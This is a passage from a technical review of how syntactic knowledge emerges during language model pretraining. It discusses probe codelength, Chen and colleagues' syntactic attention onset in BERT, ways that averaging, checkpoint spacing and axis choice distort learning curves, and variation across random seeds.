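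More data can even reverse a ranking of representations by description length. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a task where the label is whether a string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones at certain secret positions. One representation is the label itself, flipped at random in a fixed share of cases, and the other is the raw string. With a flip rate of 10%, encoding each label from the noisy representation takes about 0.47 bits. With 100-digit strings, a suitable learner needs about 100 examples to work out the secret positions, and each of those labels takes 1 bit. It then predicts every label perfectly. After 100 labels, the noisy representation has the shorter code, at 47 bits compared with 100. After 1,000, its code is 469 bits long, while the code using the raw strings is still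 about 100 bits.

Whitney and colleagues propose counting only the loss above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, which they call surplus description length:

$$L_{\text{surplus}} = \sum_{i}\max(\ell_i - \varepsilon,\ 0)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the expected loss on the $i$th label. With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, the checkpoints in the first example have surpluses of 537.6 and 320.0 bits, and the extra 100,000 labels add nothing to either. If a probe never reaches the tolerance, the surplus keeps growing with more data, which shows that the probe can't yet solve the task from those hidden states.

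The variational code also depends on the prior. The weight that took 5.5 bits to encode above would take 13.2 if the prior's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1. With a fixed prior, the codelength also depends on the scale of the hidden states. If they doubled in size, the probe could make the same predictions with a weight half as large, which would take 4.3 bits to encode even though the hidden states contained no new information.

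Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used a prior that favours weights near zero but has no fixed scale, so this problem shouldn't explain their curves. However, such a prior doesn't add up to one over all possible weights, which leaves an arbitrary constant in the probe's description length. The constant cancels in differences between checkpoints but not in ratios to step 0, so the direction of their curves is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Computing online codelengths at a few checkpoints would be a useful check.

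### Easier for a probe, easier for the model?

A property that takes few examples to extract might also be easier for the model to use. Lovering and colleagues tested a version of this idea by fine-tuning models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In the training sentences, a grammatical rule and a shortcut usually gave the same answer. One rule was subject-verb agreement, and its shortcut was to count a sentence as correct if the noun before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" is correct under both, but the same sentence with "wounds" is correct only under the shortcut.

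They built 20 datasets of this kind, covering agreement, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and questions with a missing object. Models tended to need fewer counterexamples to the shortcut before adopting the rule when the rule's codelength was short relative to the shortcut's. In a simpler experiment with sequences of numbers, an LSTM learned an easily extracted rule when only 0.1% of its training examples contradicted the shortcut, but failed to learn a rule that was hard to extract even when a large share did.

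This is good evidence that codelength predicts what a model will learn to use during fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, partly because Lovering and colleagues define codelength by training the whole classifier rather than a probe on frozen hidden states, which makes it closer to a measure of how quickly the model can adapt. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa models represented grammatical features after relatively little pretraining, but needed far more text before they preferred those features to superficial ones in fine-tuning.

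The code for a property can even be shorter in a model that uses the property less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, fine-tuned BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often answer yes because the first sentence contains all the words of the second. On test pairs where this cue gives the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy was 39% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75% after training with a method designed to reduce reliance on the cue. A linear probe for the cue also compressed its labels more after the second kind of training, by a factor of 4.8 instead of 3.2. Across models, relying less on a cue went with a shorter code for it in six of seven comparisons. One plausible reason is that a model has to detect a misleading cue to correct for it.

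Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining because a fine-tuned classifier learns from labelled examples, much as a probe does. It isn't surprising, then, that a property that is easy for one to learn tends to be easy for the other. During pretraining, the later layers learn only what improves word prediction, so they may ignore a tag that a probe can learn from 64 examples. A shorter code is therefore a reason to test by intervention whether the model uses the tag, but it doesn't show that the model does.

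## Deciding whether syntax is acquired gradually or suddenly

Most published probe curves for syntax climb over thousands of steps without an obvious jump, but *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) found that BERT acquires one kind of syntactic structure within a brief window of pretraining. These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different parts of the network, and because averaging, checkpoint spacing and the choice of axis all affect how sudden a change looks.

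### A sudden change in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained BERT-base, the 12-layer version, on Wikipedia and books with three pretraining seeds. They planned a million steps but analysed only the first 300,000, the stretch in which all three runs stayed numerically stable. With 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, that comes to about 39 billion tokens. (The paper says 39 million, which must be a slip.)

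They tracked the loss and two measures of grammar. The first was syntactic attention structure (SAS), the tendency of particular attention heads to attend to a word's syntactic neighbours. They measured it by reading a parse from the attention weights, using the best head for each relation, and computing the parse's UAS on newspaper text. The second was accuracy on BLiMP. A masked model doesn't assign a probability to a whole sentence, so they hid each token in turn and summed the log probabilities the model gave the hidden tokens. The model is right if "These patients do respect themselves" scores higher than "These patients do respect himself".

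In all three runs, UAS rose almost entirely in one short burst and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues call the start of this burst the structure onset. BLiMP accuracy turned upwards later, at what they call the capabilities onset. Both onsets fell within a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The learning rate warm-up had ended well before then, at step 10,000, so it can't explain the timing.

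Other measures changed at about the same points. Fine-tuned accuracy on most GLUE tasks jumped at the structure onset. The intrinsic dimension of the hidden states, an estimate of how many independent directions they occupy, fell just before the structure onset, rose between the two onsets and then declined again. Accuracy on some BLiMP tasks fell at the structure onset before improving, so the BLiMP average hides differences between tasks.

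### Locating the break

To date the onsets, Chen and colleagues look for the point where a score $f$ accelerates most:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t\ [f(t+\Delta)-f(t)] - [f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]$$

The first bracket is the gain over the next $\Delta$ steps and the second is the gain over the previous $\Delta$. (To find where a loss starts to drop, one has to reverse its sign first.) Here is the calculation for an invented series of scores, with $\Delta$ = 5,000:

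| Step | Score | Gain before | Gain after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | | 1 | |
| 5,000 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 24 | 2 | 16 | **14** |
| 20,000 | 40 | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| 25,000 | 52 | 12 | 3 | −9 |
| 30,000 | 55 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 35,000 | 56 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 40,000 | 56 | 0 | | |

The break is at step 15,000. Removing every second checkpoint leaves scores of 20, 22, 40, 55 and 56 at intervals of 10,000 steps. The second differences become 16, −3 and −14, and the break moves to step 10,000. Keeping the other half instead (21, 24, 52 and 56) leaves the break at 15,000. With half the checkpoints, the date therefore depends on which ones were saved, and two onsets 5,000 steps apart could appear to coincide.

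The break marks the start of a rise, whereas the steepest-rise method, which Wang, Mallinar and colleagues used for Pythia, marks its middle. In this series the middle is at about step 17,300. Dates from the two methods therefore aren't interchangeable.

The formula also returns a break for every curve, even when there is no sudden change. Scores of 20, 40, 50, 55 and 57.5 rise by less at each checkpoint, giving second differences of −10, −5 and −2.5. The formula puts the break at the fourth checkpoint because −2.5 is the largest of the three. It can therefore locate a sudden change but can't show that one occurred. A change counts as sudden only if the largest second difference clearly exceeds the others and the noise between checkpoints.

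### Suppressing the structure during training

BLiMP accuracy could rise after the structure onset without depending on it. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained further BERTs with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

$$\gamma_{ij} = A_{ij} + A_{ji}$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on masked tokens, $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend on word $i$ in the dependency tree, and $A_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in any head of any layer. An automatic parser produced the trees. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes attention between syntactic neighbours, and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the terms for "keys" cover its links with "The" and "cabinet". Because $A_{ij}$ covers every head, moving the same attention to a different head doesn't avoid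 the penalty.

These are the averages over three seeds:

| Treatment of SAS | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | GLUE, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 | 1.55 | 75% |
| promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 | 2.17 | 77% |
| suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 | 1.76 | 62% |
| suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 | 1.55 | 76% |

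The models with SAS suppressed throughout never clearly reached either onset. Their BLiMP accuracy was 7 percentage points below the ordinary models' after 100,000 steps and 13 points below after 300,000, though by then the standard errors were 5 points.

Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that much of the usual improvement on BLiMP depends on SAS or something closely tied to it. Their own conclusion, that SAS is necessary for grammatical abilities, is too strong as a general statement. Models with SAS suppressed still beat the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually represents some of the same abilities in other ways. Promoting SAS, however, made the loss and the GLUE scores much worse without clearly improving BLiMP.

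Models that had SAS suppressed for only the first 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss than ordinary models after 100,000 steps, and their structure onset was earlier and larger. The advantage was gone by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues picked 3,000 steps as the best duration by comparing losses at 100,000 steps, so part of the early advantage may be luck.

They attribute the benefit to competition between SAS and another strategy. When they suppressed SAS, the loss dropped at around step 6,000, before the structure onset in ordinary models. To find out what the suppressed model was learning, they tested it on short stretches of text of different lengths, each with one token hidden. It improved on the longest first and on shorter ones later. It also paid less attention to nearby words. These results suggest that it was using the topic and vocabulary of the wider passage, somewhat like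 a model that ignores word order.

When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before step 6,000, UAS still spiked. When they lifted it long after that step, UAS never spiked, but the damage to the model was limited. Lifting it during the early drop produced the worst models on every measure. They suggest that changing the training objective does the most harm while the model is changing rapidly.

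The penalty may disturb more than syntax. Many syntactic neighbours, such as "The" and "keys", are also next to each other in the sentence, so penalizing attention between them partly penalizes attention to adjacent words. The lower BLiMP scores could therefore come from poor use of local word order. A useful control would penalize attention between random pairs of words the same distances apart as the syntactic pairs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an entangled factor could be responsible. Their best answer is that the capabilities onset followed the structure onset even when they shifted the structure onset to different times. This makes a coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't separate syntactic attention from local attention, because the penalty would shift both.

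The intervention is still much stronger evidence than the order of two curves. It is also stronger than a comparison of finished models, where Chen and colleagues found no correlation between UAS and BLiMP accuracy across 25 seeds. The intervention shows what the model needs in order to learn grammar, but not whether a finished model uses the structure when it processes a sentence.

### Attention heads and hidden states

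A probe on hidden states and a parse read from attention can change at different speeds in the same model. The probe starts with an advantage because it is trained afresh at each checkpoint and scores well on tags even before pretraining. Without this advantage, a parse read from attention scores poorly if the heads spread their attention evenly, and it improves only when particular heads start to attend more to particular words.

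Probe scores also rose earlier, most steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 in the BERTs that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues retrained, whereas the structure onset in Chen and colleagues' models came well after step 10,000. The two sets of models have the same architecture and similar training text. Together, they suggest that parts of speech and many relations become decodable before attention heads specialize in syntax, and that BLiMP accuracy improves last. But this order comes from comparing separate runs, and runs differ in speed. In the official MultiBERTs, UAS had already levelled off by step 20,000, somewhat sooner than in Chen and colleagues' own models. Running the probes and the attention parse on the same checkpoints would settle the order.

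Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, also found evidence that attention can change abruptly. They tested Pythia models in five sizes, with ten seeds each, on tasks such as continuing a repeated string or working out who received something in a short story. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Copying only the attention weights of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the jump, so the earlier model already had nearly everything else it needed. None of the tasks was syntactic, but the same could be true of grammar. A probe would then find the syntactic information well before the model had developed the heads that move it to the right word.

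### Averages that hide jumps

Suppose a model learns five constructions, and its accuracy on each one jumps from 50% to 100% in a single step, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. Average accuracy then rises by ten points each time the number of steps doubles. With fifty constructions, the curve would look smooth, even though the model learned each one suddenly.

This seems to happen to the loss itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and followed its loss on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. They described each token's curve by

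$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))]$$

where $a$ is the training step, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that goes from 0 to 1, $\tau_i$ is the time of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is its size and $\lambda_i$ its steepness. Most tokens had one fairly sharp drop between two plateaus. Many drops came early and fewer and fewer came late, and added together they reproduced the smooth curve of the average loss. The result held across more than 110 runs with up to 6 billion weights. It is the best current evidence that a smooth average can consist of sudden changes, though the fitted curve assumes a single main drop for each token, and the study doesn't sort the tokens by grammar.

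Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, come closer to syntax. They argue that even one token's loss can be an average, because predicting the token may take several skills. Their method splits each change in a token's loss among different directions in which the weights moved:

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_{b}\ (g \cdot b)\,(d \cdot b)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the change in the token's loss from one checkpoint to the next, $g$ is the gradient of that loss at the earlier checkpoint, and $d$ is the change in the weights between them. Each $b$ is a direction in which the average loss curves sharply, and the full method adds a correction for that curvature. They then group tokens whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction.

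They first tried this on a small model that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their whole loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that required carrying a one, which made up at most 51% of any group. Grouping tokens by their loss along a single direction produced a group in which 97% of cases had a carry. In a three-layer model trained on Wikipedia, some of the groups were grammatical, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, or noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The loss on these groups changed suddenly along one direction while their total loss fell smoothly.

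The method requires very frequent checkpoints, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models. They also count hidden breakthroughs in the addition model generously, including any group whose break, as located by Chen and colleagues' formula, comes on average after the overall loss has flattened. The formula finds a break in every curve, so a group can count even if its change is small.

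BLiMP scores can mix different onsets too. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, trained models with 35 to 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For each grammatical phenomenon, they divided the sentence pairs by whether the critical phrase, the few words that decide which sentence is correct, had appeared in the training text. Accuracy reached 80% sooner on pairs with a familiar phrase than on the others, and the gap was larger than random divisions of the same sizes would produce. A single curve for the phenomenon would blend the two groups, so its onset would not show when the model learns to handle familiar phrases or when it generalizes to new ones. The delay appeared in all five phenomena they analysed, but they had dropped a sixth because it showed no delay, so the effect isn't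 universal.

Averaging over seeds can also make a sudden change look gradual. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, models of the same size learned to repeat a string at very different points in training, so an average over ten seeds would show a long slope even though every run had a jump. Chen and colleagues avoid this by plotting their three seeds separately.

Chen and colleagues' UAS averages over every relation in the treebank, which tends to smooth out jumps. It still spikes, so many relations must have improved at nearly the same time.

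### Spacing and thresholds

Wide gaps between checkpoints make a change look more sudden than it was. In the official MultiBERTs, most of the rise in both UAS and BLiMP accuracy happens between the first two checkpoints, at step 0 and step 20,000. A slow climb, a sharp jump, or separate jumps in the two measures, in either order, would all produce the same scores at those checkpoints. Chen and colleagues note this problem in their own runs. Their ordinary BERT seemed to get better at using short and long contexts at the same time, but they were saving checkpoints less often by then and may have missed one improvement coming before the other.

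A threshold can also create a jump in the score when attention changes gradually. Suppose an attention head's weight from "keys" to its syntactic head, "table", rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.3, while its weight from "keys" to "cabinet" stays at 0.2. The attention parse gets "keys" wrong until the weight on "table" passes 0.2, and right after that. Over many words with different competing weights, the score would rise more smoothly, but it would still jump if most words crossed over at about the same time.

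To rule this out, Chen and colleagues replaced UAS with the average attention on the correct word, and the jump remained. For BLiMP, they replaced right or wrong with the share of probability given to the correct sentence, $p/(p+\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the probability of the incorrect one. The rise was still abrupt, but this test is weaker than it looks. The share can also be written as

$$\frac{p}{p+\bar p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\log p - \log \bar p)}}$$

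which is itself an S-shaped function of the difference in log probability. If that difference grew steadily from −3 to 3, the share would go from 5% to 95% and do most of its rising in the middle. Plotting the difference itself would be a stricter test.

### The choice of axis

In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' models, probe performance rises most between steps 1,000 and 10,000, out of 2 million. On a linear axis, this rise would look nearly vertical because it takes up 0.45% of the width. On a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1, it would look like a gentle slope because it takes up $1/\log_{10}(2{,}000{,}000)$ of the width, or about a sixth.

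A logarithmic axis can also make it look as if learning started late. Take a score that simply closes a fixed share of the remaining gap at every step:

$$s(t) = 1 - e^{-t/5000}$$

The curve rises fastest at step 0 and slows down from there, so it has no onset. Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, however, it looks flat until a few hundred steps, climbs steeply and then levels off, with 68% of its total gain between steps 1,000 and 10,000. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) argues more generally that some features of learning curves, including S-shapes, can come from the scale of measurement rather than from how the system learns. A researcher who sees an onset on a logarithmic plot should therefore check whether the gain per step increased there.

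Chen and colleagues' result doesn't depend on whether the step axis is linear or logarithmic. They measure the size of the spike in UAS over the 5,000 steps after the structure onset. Even if the onset had come as early as step 10,000, those 5,000 steps would fill 1.7% of a linear axis of 300,000 steps and 3.2% of a logarithmic one, so the spike would look narrow on both. They also replaced the step number with the size of the weights, their distance from the starting weights, and the total distance the weights had travelled. The jumps remained, so they don't come from a stretch of unusually large updates.

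### Gradual growth in GPT-2 and Pythia

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Syntax Specialization Emerges in Language Models*, report something in between, gradual growth with a "critical period" of rapid specialization. They take BLiMP pairs such as "The author laughs loudly" and "The author laugh loudly", average the hidden states over each sentence and subtract one average from the other to get a difference vector $\Delta h$. Their Syntactic Sensitivity Index for phenomenon $p$ at layer $l$ is

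$$\mathrm{SSI}_p^{(l)} = \mathrm{Intra}_p^{(l)} - \mathrm{Inter}_p^{(l)}$$

where Intra is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors of pairs from the same phenomenon, and Inter is their average similarity to those from all other phenomena. The index is high if every agreement error shifts the hidden states in much the same direction, and errors of other kinds shift them elsewhere. It needs no trained classifier.

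They computed the index for GPT-2 models they had trained themselves and for Pythia-160M, at checkpoints whose token counts double from 1 or 2 million to 2,048 million. The index stayed near zero up to 2 million tokens and then grew steadily. It rose first for ellipsis ("She can play the violin, and he can too"), in the lower layers, and more slowly for agreement between determiners and nouns, in the upper layers. Averaging over phenomena will therefore make the rise look more gradual than it is for some of them.

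Duan and colleagues' support vector machine and regression probes showed no significant improvement over the same range, and they conclude that their index is more sensitive to learning. The probes may have failed to improve partly because the range ends so early in training. Pythia processes 2.1 million tokens per step, so 2,048 million tokens is only about step 1,000 of 143,000, which is where van der Wal and colleagues found that probe scores begin to rise. The GPT-2 runs may be just as short. Each update uses 1,280 sequences (eight processors, 20 sequences on each, eight rounds per update). If these have GPT-2's full length of 1,024 tokens, the last checkpoint comes after about 1,560 updates. The gradual growth would then come much earlier in training than Chen and colleagues' spike, and the two findings wouldn't conflict.

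The evidence for a critical period is weak. Duan and colleagues base the claim on the difference between two GPT-2 seeds, which they describe as large between 2 and 16 million tokens and smaller afterwards. But in their own statistical model, the difference is larger after 16 million tokens (0.19) than before (−0.02). Also, 16 million tokens would be as few as a dozen training updates.

The index seems to measure something relevant to the model's performance. Checkpoints with an index closer to its final value also tended to have BLiMP accuracy closer to its final value, although the relationship was modest. When Duan and colleagues switched off the 5% of neurons in a fully trained GPT-2 that responded most consistently to grammatical contrasts, the model became far worse at predicting grammatical sentences, whereas switching off random neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the neurons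 are important for prediction in general, but showing that they are specifically important for grammar would require evidence that switching them off mainly impairs the model's ability to choose between correct and incorrect sentences.

### How steady growth can look sudden

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that an ability may appear suddenly even as the mechanism behind it develops gradually. The mechanism can also keep changing after the ability has stopped changing, as Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement in Pythia in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026).

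Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, give a mathematical account of how this could work. In a simplified model with a single layer of attention, they study how closely a head lines up with a feature of the data. Early in training, this alignment $m$ grows in proportion to itself:

$$m(\tau) = m(0)\,e^{C\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is training time and $C$ depends on the shape of the loss at the start. Suppose the alignment begins at 0.001 and grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every 1,000 steps. It reaches 0.01 after 2,300 steps, 0.1 after 4,600 and 0.5 after 6,200, and it would reach 1 only 700 steps later if growth continued at the same rate. On an ordinary plot, nothing seems to happen for thousands of steps and then the curve shoots up. On a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, it is a straight line from the beginning.

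Catteau and colleagues also tested how the structure depends on the amount of text. They trained small, four-layer BERTs on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Every model had the same number of updates, so smaller sets were repeated more often. Syntactic heads appeared only above a certain amount of text, and UAS rose sharply around that point. With 5,000 sequences, the model started to memorize its text and never developed the structure. With enough text, the structure appeared abruptly during training, much as in Chen and colleagues' larger models. The four most common relations in the test sentences, including subjects and determiners, emerged at about the same amount of text, which supports the idea that many relations improve together.

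They call the change in their simplified model a phase transition, a term from physics for a change that becomes perfectly sharp in an infinitely large system. They acknowledge that experiments can't establish such a transition in BERT, because real models are finite. It is easier to check whether SAS grows steadily before it becomes visible. A researcher could save checkpoints every few hundred steps before the structure onset, take the heads that end up specializing, and plot their attention to syntactic neighbours, minus its value at step 0, on a logarithmic vertical axis. A straight line long before the spike would mean the structure had been growing at a constant percentage rate all along.

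## Separating the pattern from the random seed

Repeating a training run with another pretraining seed produces a somewhat different curve, so a jump at step 15,000 in one run may come at a different step in another. How much the runs differ depends on the measure. Probe scores for syntax usually rise at about the same time across runs, but the hidden-state directions that encode syntax can be almost unrelated from one run to another.

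### Four sources of variation

Two probe scores from the same experimental design can differ because the models had different initial weights, because they received the training text in a different order, because the probes had different random seeds, or because the researchers tested on different sentences. Suppose they pretrain $R$ models, train $P$ probes on each and test all of them on the same $n$ words. If the sources are independent, the variance of the average score is roughly

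$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{probe}}^2}{RP} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ covers both initial weights and data order. Say that scores vary by 1 point between runs and 0.3 points between probes, and that the choice of test sentences adds 0.2 points. Ten probes on one model give a standard error of 0.09 points, but the real uncertainty about the average run is 1.02 points. Two probes on each of five models cost the same amount of probing and bring it down to 0.5.

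The last term doesn't shrink with more seeds. An unusually easy test set raises every seed's curve, so its effect doesn't show up in the spread between seeds.

Published error bars often cover only one source of variation. The bands around Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' curves show the standard deviation over five pretraining seeds. Those around Chen and colleagues' BLiMP curves reflect differences between BLiMP's tasks within a run, so a narrow band there doesn't mean that another run would produce the same curve.

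Having many checkpoints from one run doesn't help separate the pattern from the random seed. The weights at step 2,000 are the weights at step 1,000 plus a thousand updates, so whatever was unusual about the run at the first checkpoint tends to persist at the second. The 154 checkpoints from a single Pythia run therefore provide only one observation of onset.

Any two measures that rise during training will correlate across checkpoints, whether or not they are connected. Van der Wal and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.99 between the probe scores of different model sizes, calculated over all tasks and checkpoints together. The correlation would be high even if the scores had nothing in common except that they rise during training and are always higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. It shows that the curves have the same broad shape, but is weak evidence that they start rising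 at the same point in training.

### Initial weights or data order?

Most suites change the initial weights and the data order together. The PolyPythias release also includes 160-million-parameter models meant to separate the two, three with only a new data order and three with only new initial weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the models meant to have new initial weights don't have them, and trained two replacements. This may undermine a result in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggesting that data order affects how different kinds of text contribute to training somewhat more than initial weights do. If its weights-only comparison used the released models, it compared models with the same initial weights.

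Other experiments suggest that both sources matter, though not for every measure. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that the two had similar effects on accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of data and no effect for familiar kinds. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), Pythia models went through the same sequence of training phases whether the text was in random order or sorted by linguistic difficulty.

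The two sources can also interact. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small Transformers on statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. They took ten of these runs and combined the initial weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original performance did not predict how well its weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other weights. If language models behave similarly, no set of initial weights is good in general, and a study that varies one source while fixing the other may get different results depending on which value it fixes.

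### Equal scores from different directions

The five MultiBERTs seeds that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues probed had similar scores throughout training, and each task's centre of gravity was at a similar depth in all of them. But when they compared the subspaces that probes used for the same task at the same step, the angles between two seeds' subspaces were consistently above 80 degrees. The angles were about 60 degrees between the retrained and official runs, which had the same initial weights but slightly different training text.

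Equal scores and large angles are easy to reconcile. Suppose model A represents nouns as (1, 0) and verbs as (−1, 0), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe that uses the first number tags every word correctly in A, and one that uses the second does so in B. Both score 100%, and their directions are 90 degrees apart. More generally, if model B's hidden states are model A's multiplied by a rotation $R$, and $W$ is A's probe, then $WR^{-1}$ makes identical predictions in B:

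$$(WR^{-1})(Rh) = Wh$$

Ordinary training does little to make two runs use the same coordinates, because swapping the same two coordinates in every hidden state, and rearranging the weights to match, leaves all of a Transformer's predictions unchanged. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions are usually within about 4 degrees of perpendicular, so angles above 80 degrees are close to what chance would produce. They don't show that the runs represent syntax differently beyond using different coordinates.

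Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that initial conditions affect the representations more than minor differences in the training data. That may be true, but runs with the same initial weights also start with the same coordinates, which would keep the angles smaller even if the runs learned quite different things. A fairer test would be to find the rotation that best matches two seeds' hidden states on one set of sentences, then try one seed's probe on the other seed's rotated states for new sentences. If the probe stayed accurate, the encodings would differ only in their coordinates.

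Some evidence suggests that the models differ in more than their coordinates. SVCCA, which ignores rotation, still gave a similarity of only about 0.64 between Saphra and Lopez's two LSTMs. The coordinates aren't completely arbitrary either. When de Varda and colleagues paired individual coordinates across two Pythia-160M seeds, the average correlation on new sentences was 0.30. This was higher than the correlation between Pythia-160M and any other model they tested, but rotation lowered it by only about 0.02.

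Seeds can also lead to differences that the usual scores don't measure. Yang and Park's 278 training runs ended with losses within 5% of one another, but after fine-tuning, the models' accuracy on cases that combined two groups of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's hidden states raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate its predictions instead left their accuracy at about 7%, so the difference was in the representations. These were small models of an artificial world, although Yang and Park got a similar benefit from copying the deep layers of Pythia models. It is unknown whether seeds with equal syntax scores differ this much in what they can do with syntax.

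### When seeds and interventions disagree

Suppressing syntactic attention structure during training lowered BLiMP accuracy. But Chen and colleagues found that among the 25 fully trained MultiBERTs, models with a higher UAS did not have higher BLiMP accuracy or lower loss.

They report $R^2$ values of −317 for BLiMP and −2,821 for the loss, but a fitted straight line can't have a negative $R^2$ on the data used to fit it. They may have treated UAS as a direct prediction of the other measure without fitting a line. The conclusion therefore rests on their scatter plots, which they describe as showing no relationship.

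The two findings are compatible if a model needs a certain amount of the structure and gains nothing from more. Suppose BLiMP accuracy rises with UAS until UAS reaches 30 and then stays flat. Among 25 ordinary models with a UAS between 40 and 50, accuracy would not correlate with UAS, but pushing UAS down to 10 would clearly lower accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a hint of such a threshold. In the models where they promoted the structure, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before UAS had levelled off.

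The structure may also help a model learn grammar and then become less important as other parts of the network take over. Its strength in the finished model would then be a poor measure of how much it had helped earlier. The comparison could also have missed a modest relationship. With 25 models, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach the usual 5% significance level only about 30% of the time.

Ordinary variation between seeds is thus a weak test of whether a model needs a structure that every seed develops. It is better suited to questions about timing, such as whether runs in which the structure appears late also improve late on BLiMP. Answering such questions would require closely spaced checkpoints from many seeds.

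### Ten seeds at each of five sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs provide the broadest check on timing. Probe scores rose between about steps 1,000 and 10,000 at all five model sizes. Codelength followed a similar course, as did the angles between probes on successive checkpoints, which were largest between those steps and then fell to about 20 degrees. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that a simpler component, heads attending to the previous token, also emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed of the smallest model.

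Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, failed, with spikes in training loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them as the only runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size on the benchmarks. That rule is risky with ten runs per model size because failed runs inflate the standard deviation, so distance from the median is safer. If two runs out of ten fail equally badly and the rest are identical, each failed run is at most two standard deviations from the average, and the rule would miss both.

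The failed runs also stood out in their weights. Van der Wal and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each run into phases, based on measures such as the size and variance of the weights. Normal runs went through the phases in order, while the two failed runs departed from that order well before their accuracy dropped. The timing of the phases varied much more in the largest model. The first transition came at step 2,000 in every run of the 160-million-parameter model, but at step 18,000 on average in the 410-million-parameter model, with a standard deviation of 22,600 steps even without the two failures. The phases are based on weights rather than syntax, but this variation is a reason not to assume that larger models are more regular.

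Models trained from different random seeds can have similar accuracy but answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on two sets of science questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because all the models were giving the same wrong answers, and settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000.

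Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in next-token predictions. They used five seeds at each size and measured how far the probabilities of two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, differ after the same context $c$:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta',c}\left[\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(v \mid c)}\right]$$

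The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $D$ is zero if the models always make the same predictions. It went through four phases:

| Steps | Difference between seeds | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | nearly constant | all tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | tokens by their overall frequency |
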